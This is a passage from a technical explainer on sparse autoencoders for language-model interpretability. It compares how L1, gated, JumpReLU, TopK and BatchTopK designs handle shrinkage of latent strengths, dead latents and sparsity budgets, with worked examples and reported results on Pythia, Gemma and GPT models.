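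They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With the same L1 penalty, a standard SAE had a normalised MSE of 0.061 with 35.7 active latents per token, while one with a larger encoder had an MSE of 0.055 with 31.1 active latents. The two SAEs learned separate dictionaries, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

Whether the amortisation gap includes shrinkage depends on how the best code is defined. If the best code is the one with the lowest L1-penalised loss, it is itself shrunken, so the previous section's one-feature encoder, with a bias of −λ/2, has no amortisation gap despite its full shrinkage of λ/2. If the best code is the most accurate one with at most k active latents, it has no shrinkage, and an L1 SAE's shrinkage counts towards its gap. Studies that use the second definition, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, need a separate measurement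 such as γ to distinguish shrinkage from the rest of the gap.

The encoder can choose the wrong latents as well as the wrong strengths, and refitting corrects only the strengths. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that builds up a set of latents and solves for their best strengths. The sets of latents chosen by the two methods overlapped by about 82%. The paper attributes an improvement of 0.024 in relative error to the better strengths.

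However, a better solver can't make up for a poor dictionary. In experiments on artificial data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced trained SAEs' encoders with an iterative solver but kept their dictionaries. The modified SAEs still performed worse than sparse coding, which also uses such a solver while learning the dictionary. Comparing a finished SAE's encoder with a solver can therefore understate the harm done by a one-step encoder, since the encoder also influenced which directions the SAE learned.

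The L1 penalty may damage the dictionary too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced their SAEs' encoders with a greedy solver, which let them set the number of active latents. With ten latents per token, a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 preserved the model's predictions better than one from an SAE trained at about ten. They caution that this could be partly an artefact, because standard SAEs have many barely active latents that inflate L0. If the effect is real, a strong penalty leaves errors in the dictionary's directions that neither γ nor refitting would reveal.

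## Can shrinkage be corrected after training or by a gentler penalty?

The simplest repair is to train an SAE with the L1 penalty as usual and raise its latents' strengths afterwards. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey tried this in 2024 on Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. For each layer they trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the 512-number residual stream. They used λ = 0.002 and averaged the squared error over the 512 numbers, so by the one-feature formula each active latent should lose about 0.5. The SAEs had 13 to 81 active latents per token. On average, the reconstructions had 84% to 89% of the activations' norm in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last.

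### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a multiplier that scales its strength after the ReLU. They trained a few chosen parameters on reconstruction error alone and froze the rest. The table gives the average results over the six layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's next-token loss, and the perplexity gap is how much perplexity rises when the reconstruction replaces the model's original activations.

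| Parameters trained | Fall in MSE | Fall in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty kept (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multipliers | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder offset and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The last version also raised the norm ratios in the first five layers to between 92% and 98%. None of these versions changed which latents were active, because a positive multiplier cannot switch a latent on or off.

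About a third of the best version's improvement in perplexity came from letting the decoder directions move, although they turned by only about 11° on average. In the last layer, MSE fell by 12%, more than in any other layer, even though the norm ratio was already close to 1. Fine-tuning was therefore correcting something besides an overall loss of length.

Wright and Sharkey also tried training the encoder, and the number of active latents rose drastically, even when they trained only the encoder's bias and the multipliers. Only the L1 penalty had discouraged extra active latents. Without it, switching on any latent that lowers the error even slightly improves the loss, and raising the bias switches more latents on. A higher bias also lets through interference that the lower one had screened out.

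### Frequent latents shrank more

The one-feature calculation predicts that every latent falls short by the same amount, however strong it is and however often it is active. Wright and Sharkey tested this at layer 5 by measuring how much fine-tuning raised each latent's average strength. As predicted, the rise had almost no correlation with the logarithm of the latent's original strength (−0.08), but this support is weaker after controlling for frequency, which changed the correlation to 0.38. Contrary to the prediction, the rise had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the latent's frequency, and 0.65 after controlling for strength.

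Regression dilution can't explain the pattern, because it weakens rare latents most and fine-tuning a multiplier does not undo it. A more likely explanation is that features interfere with one another more than assumed. A latent that is active on many tokens shares them with many other latents, so the shortfall depends on how their directions overlap. Wright and Sharkey did not test this explanation.

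### Rescaling and shifting a frozen SAE

No single multiplier can undo a constant loss at every strength, but adding the lost amount back whenever the latent is active can.

In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied both kinds of correction to L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. They froze the SAEs, then learned a factor and a shift for each latent that change its strength but not whether it is active. This removed the shrinkage, but the SAEs performed only a little better than before at a given L0. Most of the gap to gated SAEs with the same number of latents remained, which suggests that shrinkage is not the main problem with L1 SAEs.

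The test froze the choice of active latents and the directions of the encoder and decoder, so the rest of the gated design's advantage must come from these. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated SAEs learn better directions, which implies that the L1 penalty damages the directions as well as the strengths. A plausible mechanism is that a latent that falls short by λ/2 leaves part of its feature, (λ/2)d, in the reconstruction error. Gradient descent then turns the decoder directions of the other latents active on that token towards d, which reduces the error.

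It is less certain how much of the damage lies in the decoder. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' solver experiment, the gated dictionaries had only a small advantage at most sparsity levels, and the best L1 dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. Most of the difference may therefore lie in how the encoder selects latents, and some may come from how L0 counts them. Rescaling and shifting do not turn off an L1 SAE's many barely active latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that pruning these might close part of the gap. On layer 3 of Pythia-70m, setting every strength below a fixed threshold to zero halved an L1 SAE's L0 and raised the model's loss by only about 0.08.

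More direct evidence about the dictionary comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. Their method has no encoder. For each activation, a solver finds the strengths that minimise the L1-penalised loss. A second step refits the active strengths without the penalty, and only then does the decoder learn from them. The correction thus happens throughout training, before shrunken strengths can affect the directions. They tested the refitting step on Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, choosing λ separately so that both versions had about 110 active latents:

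| | Without refitting | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
| λ needed | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Variance explained (R²) | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Dead latents | 9,767 | 0 |
| Similarity of dictionaries from different training runs | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The similarity score is the average cosine between matched decoder directions. About 3,200 duplicated latents account for part of the 0.84, but the score was still 0.81 with the full method, which removes them. The version without refitting also needed twice the penalty, so the comparison does not separate the effect of shrunken strengths from that of a larger λ. Shrinkage during training can evidently ruin a dictionary, but it doesn't always. On CLIP, an image model, refitting raised the explained variance from 0.87 to 0.92 but hardly changed the similarity between runs.

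### Penalties that flatten

The other approach is to change the penalty itself. If a latent at strength f costs P(f), the one-feature loss is (g − a)² + P(a), and its slope is zero where

a = g − P′(a)/2

So the shortfall is half the penalty's slope at the latent's final strength. For L1, that slope is the same everywhere. A penalty that rises steeply near zero and then levels off would still discourage weak activations while leaving strong ones almost alone. Researchers have tried several such curves. Their slopes, with all scaling constants set to 1, are:

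| Strength f | L1: f | Square root: √f | Low power: f^0.2 | Hyperbolic tangent: tanh(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A latent that ends up at strength 10 therefore loses 0.5 under L1, 0.08 under the square root, less than 0.02 under the low power and practically nothing under tanh. Near zero, the square root and the low power push much harder than L1, while tanh pushes about as hard as L1.

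In a 2024 trial on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, SAEs with a square-root penalty reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs for most values of L0, but not for values of about 15 or lower. The norm ratio improved most, as expected from the slopes of the penalties. Taking the square root twice, which bends the curve further, gave worse results than taking it once.

A penalty that is steep near zero can keep gradient descent from reaching a better solution. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and the latent meant to represent it currently reads 0.01. The reconstruction error pushes the latent up with a slope of about 4, but the square-root penalty pushes it down with a slope of 5, so it falls to zero, where the loss is 4. At a strength of about 1.8, the loss would have been only 1.4. Under L1, the downward slope is 1, so the latent grows.

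Karvonen, Wright and colleagues designed p-annealing to avoid this problem in their study of chess and Othello models. The penalty is λ Σ f_i^p. Training starts with p = 1 (ordinary L1), and after 10,000 steps p begins to fall gradually to 0.2. By then most latents have become useful and activate strongly enough to be on the flatter part of the penalty curve. Lowering p would also change the total penalty, so the method keeps adjusting λ to hold it steady on recent data.

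In board games, unlike ordinary text, researchers can list properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and measure how well the best single latent detects each one. On this measure, SAEs trained with p-annealing beat L1 SAEs and did about as well as gated SAEs, which take more compute to train. The p-annealed and gated SAEs also improved relative reconstruction bias by similar amounts, though gated SAEs sometimes scored higher on loss recovered.

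### The cost of the tanh penalty

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix shrinkage with the penalty (A/B) tanh(Bf). Its slope is A at zero, and B determines how quickly it levels off. SAEs trained this way recovered more of the model's loss than L1 SAEs at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that were active very often, in the most extreme cases on more than 10% of tokens. Neither varying A and B over a wide range nor making small changes to the architecture solved the problem, so the team set the method aside. Anthropic asked readers to treat these informal notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

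Anthropic had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 helps by penalising strong activations. Under L1, a latent that is strongly active on a tenth of all tokens incurs a large penalty, while under tanh each activation adds at most A/B to the penalty, no matter how strong it is. The team doubted the simplest version of this idea because it implies that a large enough tanh penalty would eliminate the frequent latents, which did not happen. The shape of the tanh curve may partly explain why. Where the slope is close to zero, even a tenfold increase in A leaves it close to zero, so the penalty still has little effect on gradient descent.

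Whatever the cause, this result casts doubt on judging SAEs by L0 and loss recovered. The tanh SAEs scored better on both measures, but people found their latents harder to understand.

### What remains in use

The tanh penalty came back within a year. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines it with the JumpReLU activation and adds a small penalty that helps inactive latents recover. The sparsity term is

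λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖)

Multiplying by the length of d_i keeps rescaling a latent from changing its penalty, so the decoder directions no longer need to have length one. The recipe raises λ gradually from zero to a suggested final value of about 20.

With λ = 20 and directions of length one, the penalty adds a nearly fixed amount to the loss for each active feature. Leaving out a feature of strength g adds g² to the squared error, while representing it in full adds a penalty of about 20. The loss is therefore lowest when features weaker than √20, or about 4.5, are dropped and stronger ones are kept with almost no shrinkage. An L1 penalty that dropped the same features would also subtract 4.5 from all the others. For comparison, the recipe scales activations to an average length of √n, which is about 45 when n is 2,048.

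Anthropic did not report whether the overly frequent latents disappeared, and said it had not tested every choice in the recipe separately. Others have adopted the penalty for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a model component's output from that component's input. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, includes the penalty in its training objective. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses it for vision models, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows Anthropic's recipe closely.

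The other gentle penalties are less widely used. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses p-annealing on Pythia-160M, both as a baseline and in combination with its own method. Only about 73% of the latents stayed alive with p-annealing alone, compared with almost all of them with the combination.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* keeps L1 but gives each latent its own λ, which falls as the latent's average activation rises. Consistently active latents get almost no L1 penalty. But the average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive. If two latents are equally strong when active but one is active a tenth as often, its average is a tenth of the other's, so it gets a heavier penalty, up to a cap. This is a drawback for safety work, where the features of interest may be rare. The method also adds a ridge penalty on squared activations, which reintroduces some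 shrinkage.

Fine-tuning after training is also still used, but for a different purpose. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) uses the last 25 million training tokens to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This closes 20% to 50% of the gap in next-token loss. Unlike Wright and Sharkey, Karvonen keeps any sparsity penalty in place during this step, so the encoder can safely be trained too. The method also helps TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, so shrinkage can't be the only error it corrects. On tests of the latents themselves, it improved some results and worsened others.

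## How do gated and JumpReLU autoencoders avoid shrinkage?

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strong each one is, throughout training. Only the choice of latents needs pressure towards sparsity, because weakening a latent that stays active does not reduce the number of active latents. An L1 penalty affects both the choice and the estimate, and corrections made after training come too late to stop it from affecting the dictionary.

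### The gated encoder

The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two readings for every latent:

π_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

π_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

The gate reading determines whether the latent is active, and the magnitude reading determines its strength:

f_i = ReLU(π_mag,i) if π_gate,i > 0, and 0 otherwise

Both readings use the same direction for each latent and differ only in scale and offset. Row i of W_mag is row i of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(r_i). A gated SAE therefore has only two more parameters per latent than an L1 SAE, r_i and a second offset, whereas two independent weight matrices would make the SAE about 50% larger. On a one-layer language model, independent matrices gave slightly worse results than shared ones. Removing r_i, so that the readings could differ only by an offset, also made the results slightly worse.

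### Training the gate

The natural loss would be the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of open gates, but gradient descent cannot minimise it. A gate is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 when its reading crosses zero. Like L0, it has zero slope almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no information about whether the gate should have been open.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the gate with a substitute task. Their loss has three terms:

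L = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

The first term is the error of the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate readings, which have a useful slope. With these two terms alone, only the penalty would send gradients to b_gate, and it would lower b_gate until every gate was shut. The third term prevents this by penalizing the error when the decoder reconstructs the activation using the gate readings as strengths. Together, the second and third terms are the ordinary L1 loss, so the gate learns to detect features much as an L1 SAE's encoder does.

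The gate readings shrink as a result, but this does not affect the output, which depends only on whether they are positive. The parameters r_i and b_mag appear only in the first term, so training adjusts them for reconstruction alone. Together they can rescale a latent's active strengths by any common factor, so once training has converged, no such rescaling can reduce the error. This is essentially the condition for the relative reconstruction bias, γ, to equal 1.

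Let the input contain a single feature, x = g d, and let the latent's row of W_gate be d. Setting b_gate = −λ/2 then minimises the sum of the last two terms of the loss, as in an L1 SAE, so the gate opens when g exceeds λ/2. Setting r = 0 and b_mag = 0 minimises the first term and makes the magnitude reading equal to g. With λ = 1, the gated SAE reads a feature of strength 2 as 2, where an L1 SAE reads 1.5, and a feature of strength 0.6 as 0.6, where an L1 SAE reads 0.1. Both read a feature of strength 0.4 as 0. The gated design therefore restores the full strength of features above the L1 penalty's cut-off but still removes those below it, so an alarm based on a gated latent could still miss a faint feature.

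The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the term's gradients do not change the decoder's weights. Otherwise, the shrunken gate readings would influence the directions in the dictionary. Unfreezing the decoder made the results worse on the one-layer model, which supports the idea that the L1 penalty damages directions as well as strengths. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues later got results about as good without freezing the decoder, by multiplying each gate reading in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

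### What the gated design gains

Shrinkage disappears almost completely, and the SAE needs fewer than half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. The table uses results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and pairs SAEs that have similar loss recovered. Each layer has two kinds of component, MLP and attention.

| Site | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
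|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.88 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 1.00 |
| MLP output | L1 | 56.8 | 87.2% | 0.89 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.8% | 1.00 |
| Attention output | L1 | 32.6 | 86.0% | 0.80 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 85.9% | 1.00 |

Each training step of a gated SAE takes 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice, once for the output and once for the substitute task. To keep the comparison fair, the L1 SAEs had 50% more latents (196,608 rather than 131,072). Total training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because much of that time is spent producing or loading the language model's activations.

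The gated SAEs also did better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. Correct strengths explain only a small part of this advantage (see the previous section), and some of it may come from removing barely active latents.

### One path with a threshold

The JumpReLU activation function achieves the same separation with a single reading:

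JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own learned positive threshold θ, which determines whether the latent activates but not how strongly.

Suppose four latents have readings of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 on one activation. The first two features are present, at strengths of 2.0 and 0.9. The other two are absent, and the reading of 0.3 is interference.

| Reading | True strength | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 0.5 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
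|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain ReLU keeps the false positive. Lowering the bias removes it but also reduces both real features by 0.5, which is 25% of the first and 56% of the second. JumpReLU outputs the correct value for all four.

A JumpReLU's threshold can filter out interference only because the interference is weaker than the real features. In the toy case from the section on the L1 penalty, readings are spread around 2 when the feature is present and around 0 when it is absent. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 passes readings of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 through unchanged. But it is still active on 16% of the inputs without the feature and misses about 2% of the inputs with it. It also keeps any interference in the readings it passes.

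A gated SAE with shared weights computes exactly this function. Let u be the part of latent i's gate reading that depends on x, before adding b_gate, and let ρ = exp(r_i). The gate is open when u + b_gate > 0, and the magnitude reading is z = ρu + b_mag. Rewriting the gate's condition in terms of z gives

z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

The right-hand side is the JumpReLU threshold. For example, with ρ = 1.2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0.1, the threshold is 0.7. If u = 0.6, the gate is open and z is 0.82, above the threshold. If u = 0.4, the gate is shut and z is 0.58, below it. A negative threshold would have no effect, because the ReLU already removes negative readings. The two designs can therefore represent the same encoders, and any difference in their results comes from training.

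The jump has drawbacks too. If a latent's threshold is 0.5, a reading of 0.49 gives a strength of 0 and a reading of 0.51 gives a strength of 0.51, so two nearly identical activations can look quite different. The jump also causes errors in integrated gradients, a method that estimates a variable's effect by adding up slopes along a path from a baseline to its current value. As the reading rises from 0 to 2, the latent's strength rises by 2, but the slopes add up to only 1.5 because the jump at 0.5 contributes no slope. Researchers who use such methods to trace how latents affect one another can underestimate those effects.

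Gated and JumpReLU encoders use step functions, which language models don't contain, so they might also find features the model can't access, as discussed in the first section. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on held-out text, but they acknowledge that their evaluations did not test whether the latents have a causal role in the model's computation.

### Learning a threshold that has no slope

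In their paper on JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues drop the L1 penalty altogether and penalise the number of active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents active on the token. This penalty does not depend on how strongly they activate, so it cannot cause shrinkage the way L1 does. Its gradient with respect to the encoder and decoder weights is zero, which is an advantage in this design because those weights are then trained only on the reconstruction error. The penalty adjusts only the thresholds.

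The loss seems to have no slope with respect to the thresholds either. For an activation of 0.8, moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The same is true of nearly every activation, so ordinary gradient descent would leave θ where it started.

The average loss over all possible activations behaves differently. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on the small share of tokens whose readings lie between those values. Raising it by half as much switches the latent off on about half as many tokens. The average loss thus changes smoothly with θ, and its slope is

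(R − λ) × p(θ)

R is the average reduction in squared error from keeping the latent active on tokens whose reading is exactly θ. The density of readings at θ, p(θ), measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects. If borderline activations reduce the error by more than λ on average, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold to keep more of them. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises.

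To calculate the reduction on one token, let e be the error that remains when the latent is off. Switching it on at strength θ changes the squared error from ‖e‖² to ‖e − θd‖², a reduction of

2θ(d·e) − θ²

With a single feature at strength θ and no other active latents, e = θd and the reduction in squared error is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. Features stronger than this come out at full strength, and weaker ones are set to zero. With λ = 1, features of strength 2 and 0.6 come out as 2 and 0. The rule also takes account of redundancy. If other latents already account for half of the feature, e = θd/2 and the reduction is zero, so removing the latent lowers the loss at any positive λ.

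Training cannot compute R and p(θ) exactly, because almost no reading in a batch equals θ. It estimates them using only the readings within a narrow window of width ε centred on θ. Suppose that θ = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.005, and that two tokens in a batch have readings between 0.0995 and 0.1005. If keeping the latent reduces the squared error by 0.012 on one and 0.002 on the other, the average reduction of 0.007 exceeds λ, so the update lowers the threshold.

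In code, the forward calculation uses the true step function, but the gradient calculation replaces its slope with an artificial one. Inside the window, the slope with respect to θ is −1/ε for the step that counts active latents and −θ/ε for the latent's strength. Outside the window, both are zero. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Programmers often use such estimators simply because they work, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these artificial gradients over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the slope of the average loss.

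A very small ε makes the estimate noisy because the window contains few readings, while a large ε biases it by including readings that are not borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers, provided the activations were first scaled to have a mean squared length of one. Replacing the sharp-edged window with smoother weightings made little difference.

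### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with a range of sparsity levels at each of these locations. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on the model's activations over 8 billion tokens.

At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently had lower downstream loss than the gated SAEs. They matched the TopK SAEs or did slightly better. Human raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable. Since gated and JumpReLU SAEs can represent the same encoders, the gap between them suggests that training on L0 directly works better than the gated design's substitute task.

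JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train, because they avoid the second decoder pass that gated SAEs need and the partial sorting that TopK SAEs use to find the k largest activations. Few JumpReLU latents died, whereas about 40% of the latents in gated SAEs trained with the original loss were dead at layer 20, even though training periodically reset dead latents. The gated variant that multiplies the penalty by decoder length did not need resets.

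Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the alternatives, which seems fair. The full comparison used only one language model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

### Latents that are active too often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs, which also had fewer of them. But gated SAEs had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

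Very frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, which is fewer than about 79 latents in a dictionary of 131,000. Fifty such latents would supply at least five of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable part of an L0 of 50 or 100. They therefore appear among a token's active latents much more often than their share of the dictionary suggests.

This may be because the L0 penalty, unlike L1, is the same for strong and weak activations. Anthropic considered a similar explanation when its tanh penalty produced the same problem. The penalty on gated SAEs still grows with the strength of the gate readings, which would discourage such latents.

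JumpReLU's fidelity gains may come partly from latents that fire very frequently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs could already be close to the best possible trade-off between sparsity and fidelity for SAEs without such latents. If so, a JumpReLU SAE would lose some of its advantage over gated SAEs if these latents were removed. JumpReLU would then do better on downstream loss at equal L0 partly because of its least interpretable latents.

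The JumpReLU design offers a direct way to remove high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency is the average of its step function over a batch, so the window method also provides a gradient for a penalty on frequency. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added such a penalty for high-frequency latents to its usual sparsity penalty. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

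### How recent releases train JumpReLU SAEs

JumpReLU became a common choice for large public collections of SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Gemma Scope 2 extends this to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

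The main change to the recipe is that researchers now choose the L0 they want instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The JumpReLU paper already included a loss of this kind, and McDougall and colleagues use the penalty

λ (2/L*) (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

where L* is the target number of active latents. They raise λ gradually from zero over the first 50,000 training steps.

With the original loss, each additional active latent adds λ to the penalty. With this penalty, the change depends on how many latents are already active. For a target of 50, going from 60 active latents to 61 increases the penalty by 0.84λ, but going from 40 to 41 reduces it by 0.76λ. If training applies the formula to each token separately, as written, it encourages latents to become active on simple tokens even when they slightly worsen the reconstruction. It also pulls every token towards the same number of active latents.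 *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives variation in this number between tokens as one reason to prefer JumpReLU to TopK, and the pull weakens that reason. Applying the penalty to the batch average instead would set the overall L0 without this pull.

Gemma Scope 2 also uses a Matryoshka loss, which adds up the losses of several nested SAEs, each made from the first *n* latents of the full dictionary for a different *n* (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). The earliest latents must therefore give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to represent broad features. This is meant to reduce absorption, an error that correct strengths don't prevent and that a later section covers. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, using Karvonen's method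 from the previous section.

Other groups have adopted much of this recipe. He et al. trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active latents, λ = 1 and ε = 0.001. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same targets, λ and ε for JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on medical text, combines the same λ and ε with a quadratic penalty and targets of 20 or more. Anthropic's 2025 recipe, which uses a tanh penalty, is an exception.

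The value ε = 0.001 has thus become a default, but it is in the same units as the readings. If the activations are 50 times longer, a window of that width is 50 times narrower relative to them and contains far fewer readings. Anyone reusing the value should check that their activations have the scale for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose it.

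## What do TopK autoencoders fix, and what do they make worse?

A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents per token. Its encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the k largest scores as strengths and sets the rest to zero. The number k is the SAE's active budget. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this design in 2013, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2024 for SAEs on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They train on reconstruction error alone:

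L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK with k = 2 turns the previous section's example readings of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 into 2.0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the same correct answer that JumpReLU gives. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK encoder without an offset is a JumpReLU encoder whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents exceed it.

### Why the strengths stop shrinking

If a token contains one feature at strength g and its latent is selected with strength a, the loss is (g − a)², which is lowest at a = g. Weakening the latent lowers the penalty under L1, but it has no such benefit under TopK, because a latent takes up one of the k places whether its strength is 0.1 or 10. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK for this reason. The refitting tests described earlier found no average shortfall in TopK SAEs.

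TopK also lets researchers choose L0 directly, and it removes many weak, spurious activations. Gao and colleagues tested the second effect by building simple rules from short word patterns to predict when each latent is active. At a similar L0, the rules identified over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false positives.

TopK does not remove errors in the encoder's readings. In the first section's worked example, TopK with k = 2 selects the right two latents but returns (1.5, 0, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0).

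### Latents that never win selection

A latent outside the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it is trained only on tokens where it is in the top k. A latent that never makes the top k gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died, which wasted computation and raised the reconstruction error. Dead latents can also distort comparisons between designs. Karvonen and colleagues believe that a high share of dead latents made ReLU SAEs look misleadingly good on an early version of SAEBench's absorption test.

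Two changes to training prevent most of these deaths. Each latent's encoder row starts out parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent responds to the same direction it contributes. An auxiliary loss, AuxK, then gives dead latents something to learn from. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the main reconstruction misses. The dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct e, and their attempt ê adds a term to the loss:

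α‖e − ê‖², with α usually 1/32

Dead latents therefore learn directions that the live ones miss. Once a latent scores highly enough on some tokens to enter the top k, it trains normally. The extra term increases computation by about 10%. In the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, 7% of the 16 million latents were still dead, or more than a million.

### One budget for every token

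A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents, k, for a comma as for a technical term. If the comma's activation contains fewer than k features, the extra latents contribute little. If the technical term's activation contains more than k features, the SAE has to leave some out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably suboptimal and that limiting the average number of active latents would be better.

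A full budget also means that one latent can become active only if another becomes inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* gives the example of a yellow shovel. It is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active when the word "yellow" appears, but in a TopK SAE any new latents for "yellow" must displace others. Such losses also occur without a fixed budget. In a JumpReLU SAE, which has none, adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents.

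Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, share the budget across a training batch. For a batch of n tokens, they keep the n × k largest scores in the whole batch, whichever tokens these belong to. With two tokens and k = 2, both methods keep four scores:

| Token | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0, 0.4 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 2.5, 2.0 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 |

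If the scores are the true strengths and the directions are at right angles, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores. For TopK, this is 0.10 on token A and 2.29 on token B, or 2.39 in total. For BatchTopK, it is 0.26 on token A and 0.04 on token B, or 0.30 in total.

After training, a token's latents should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest strength kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The batch above would contribute 1.5 to that average. The finished SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents.

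In one BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. It was lowest for the token that marks the start of a text, whose activation carries little information. BatchTopK SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, they also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU SAEs at k = 16, 32 and 64, but lower downstream loss only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were as interpretable.

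Activations with larger norms tend to produce higher scores. Unless the inputs have similar norms, a budget shared across tokens may therefore give some tokens more latents because their activations are large, not because they contain more features.

Other methods divide the budget differently. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to predict how complex each input is, and sets k based on the prediction. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses transcoders that share a budget across a model's layers, and still relies on a version of the AuxK loss.

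### Overfitting to the training budget

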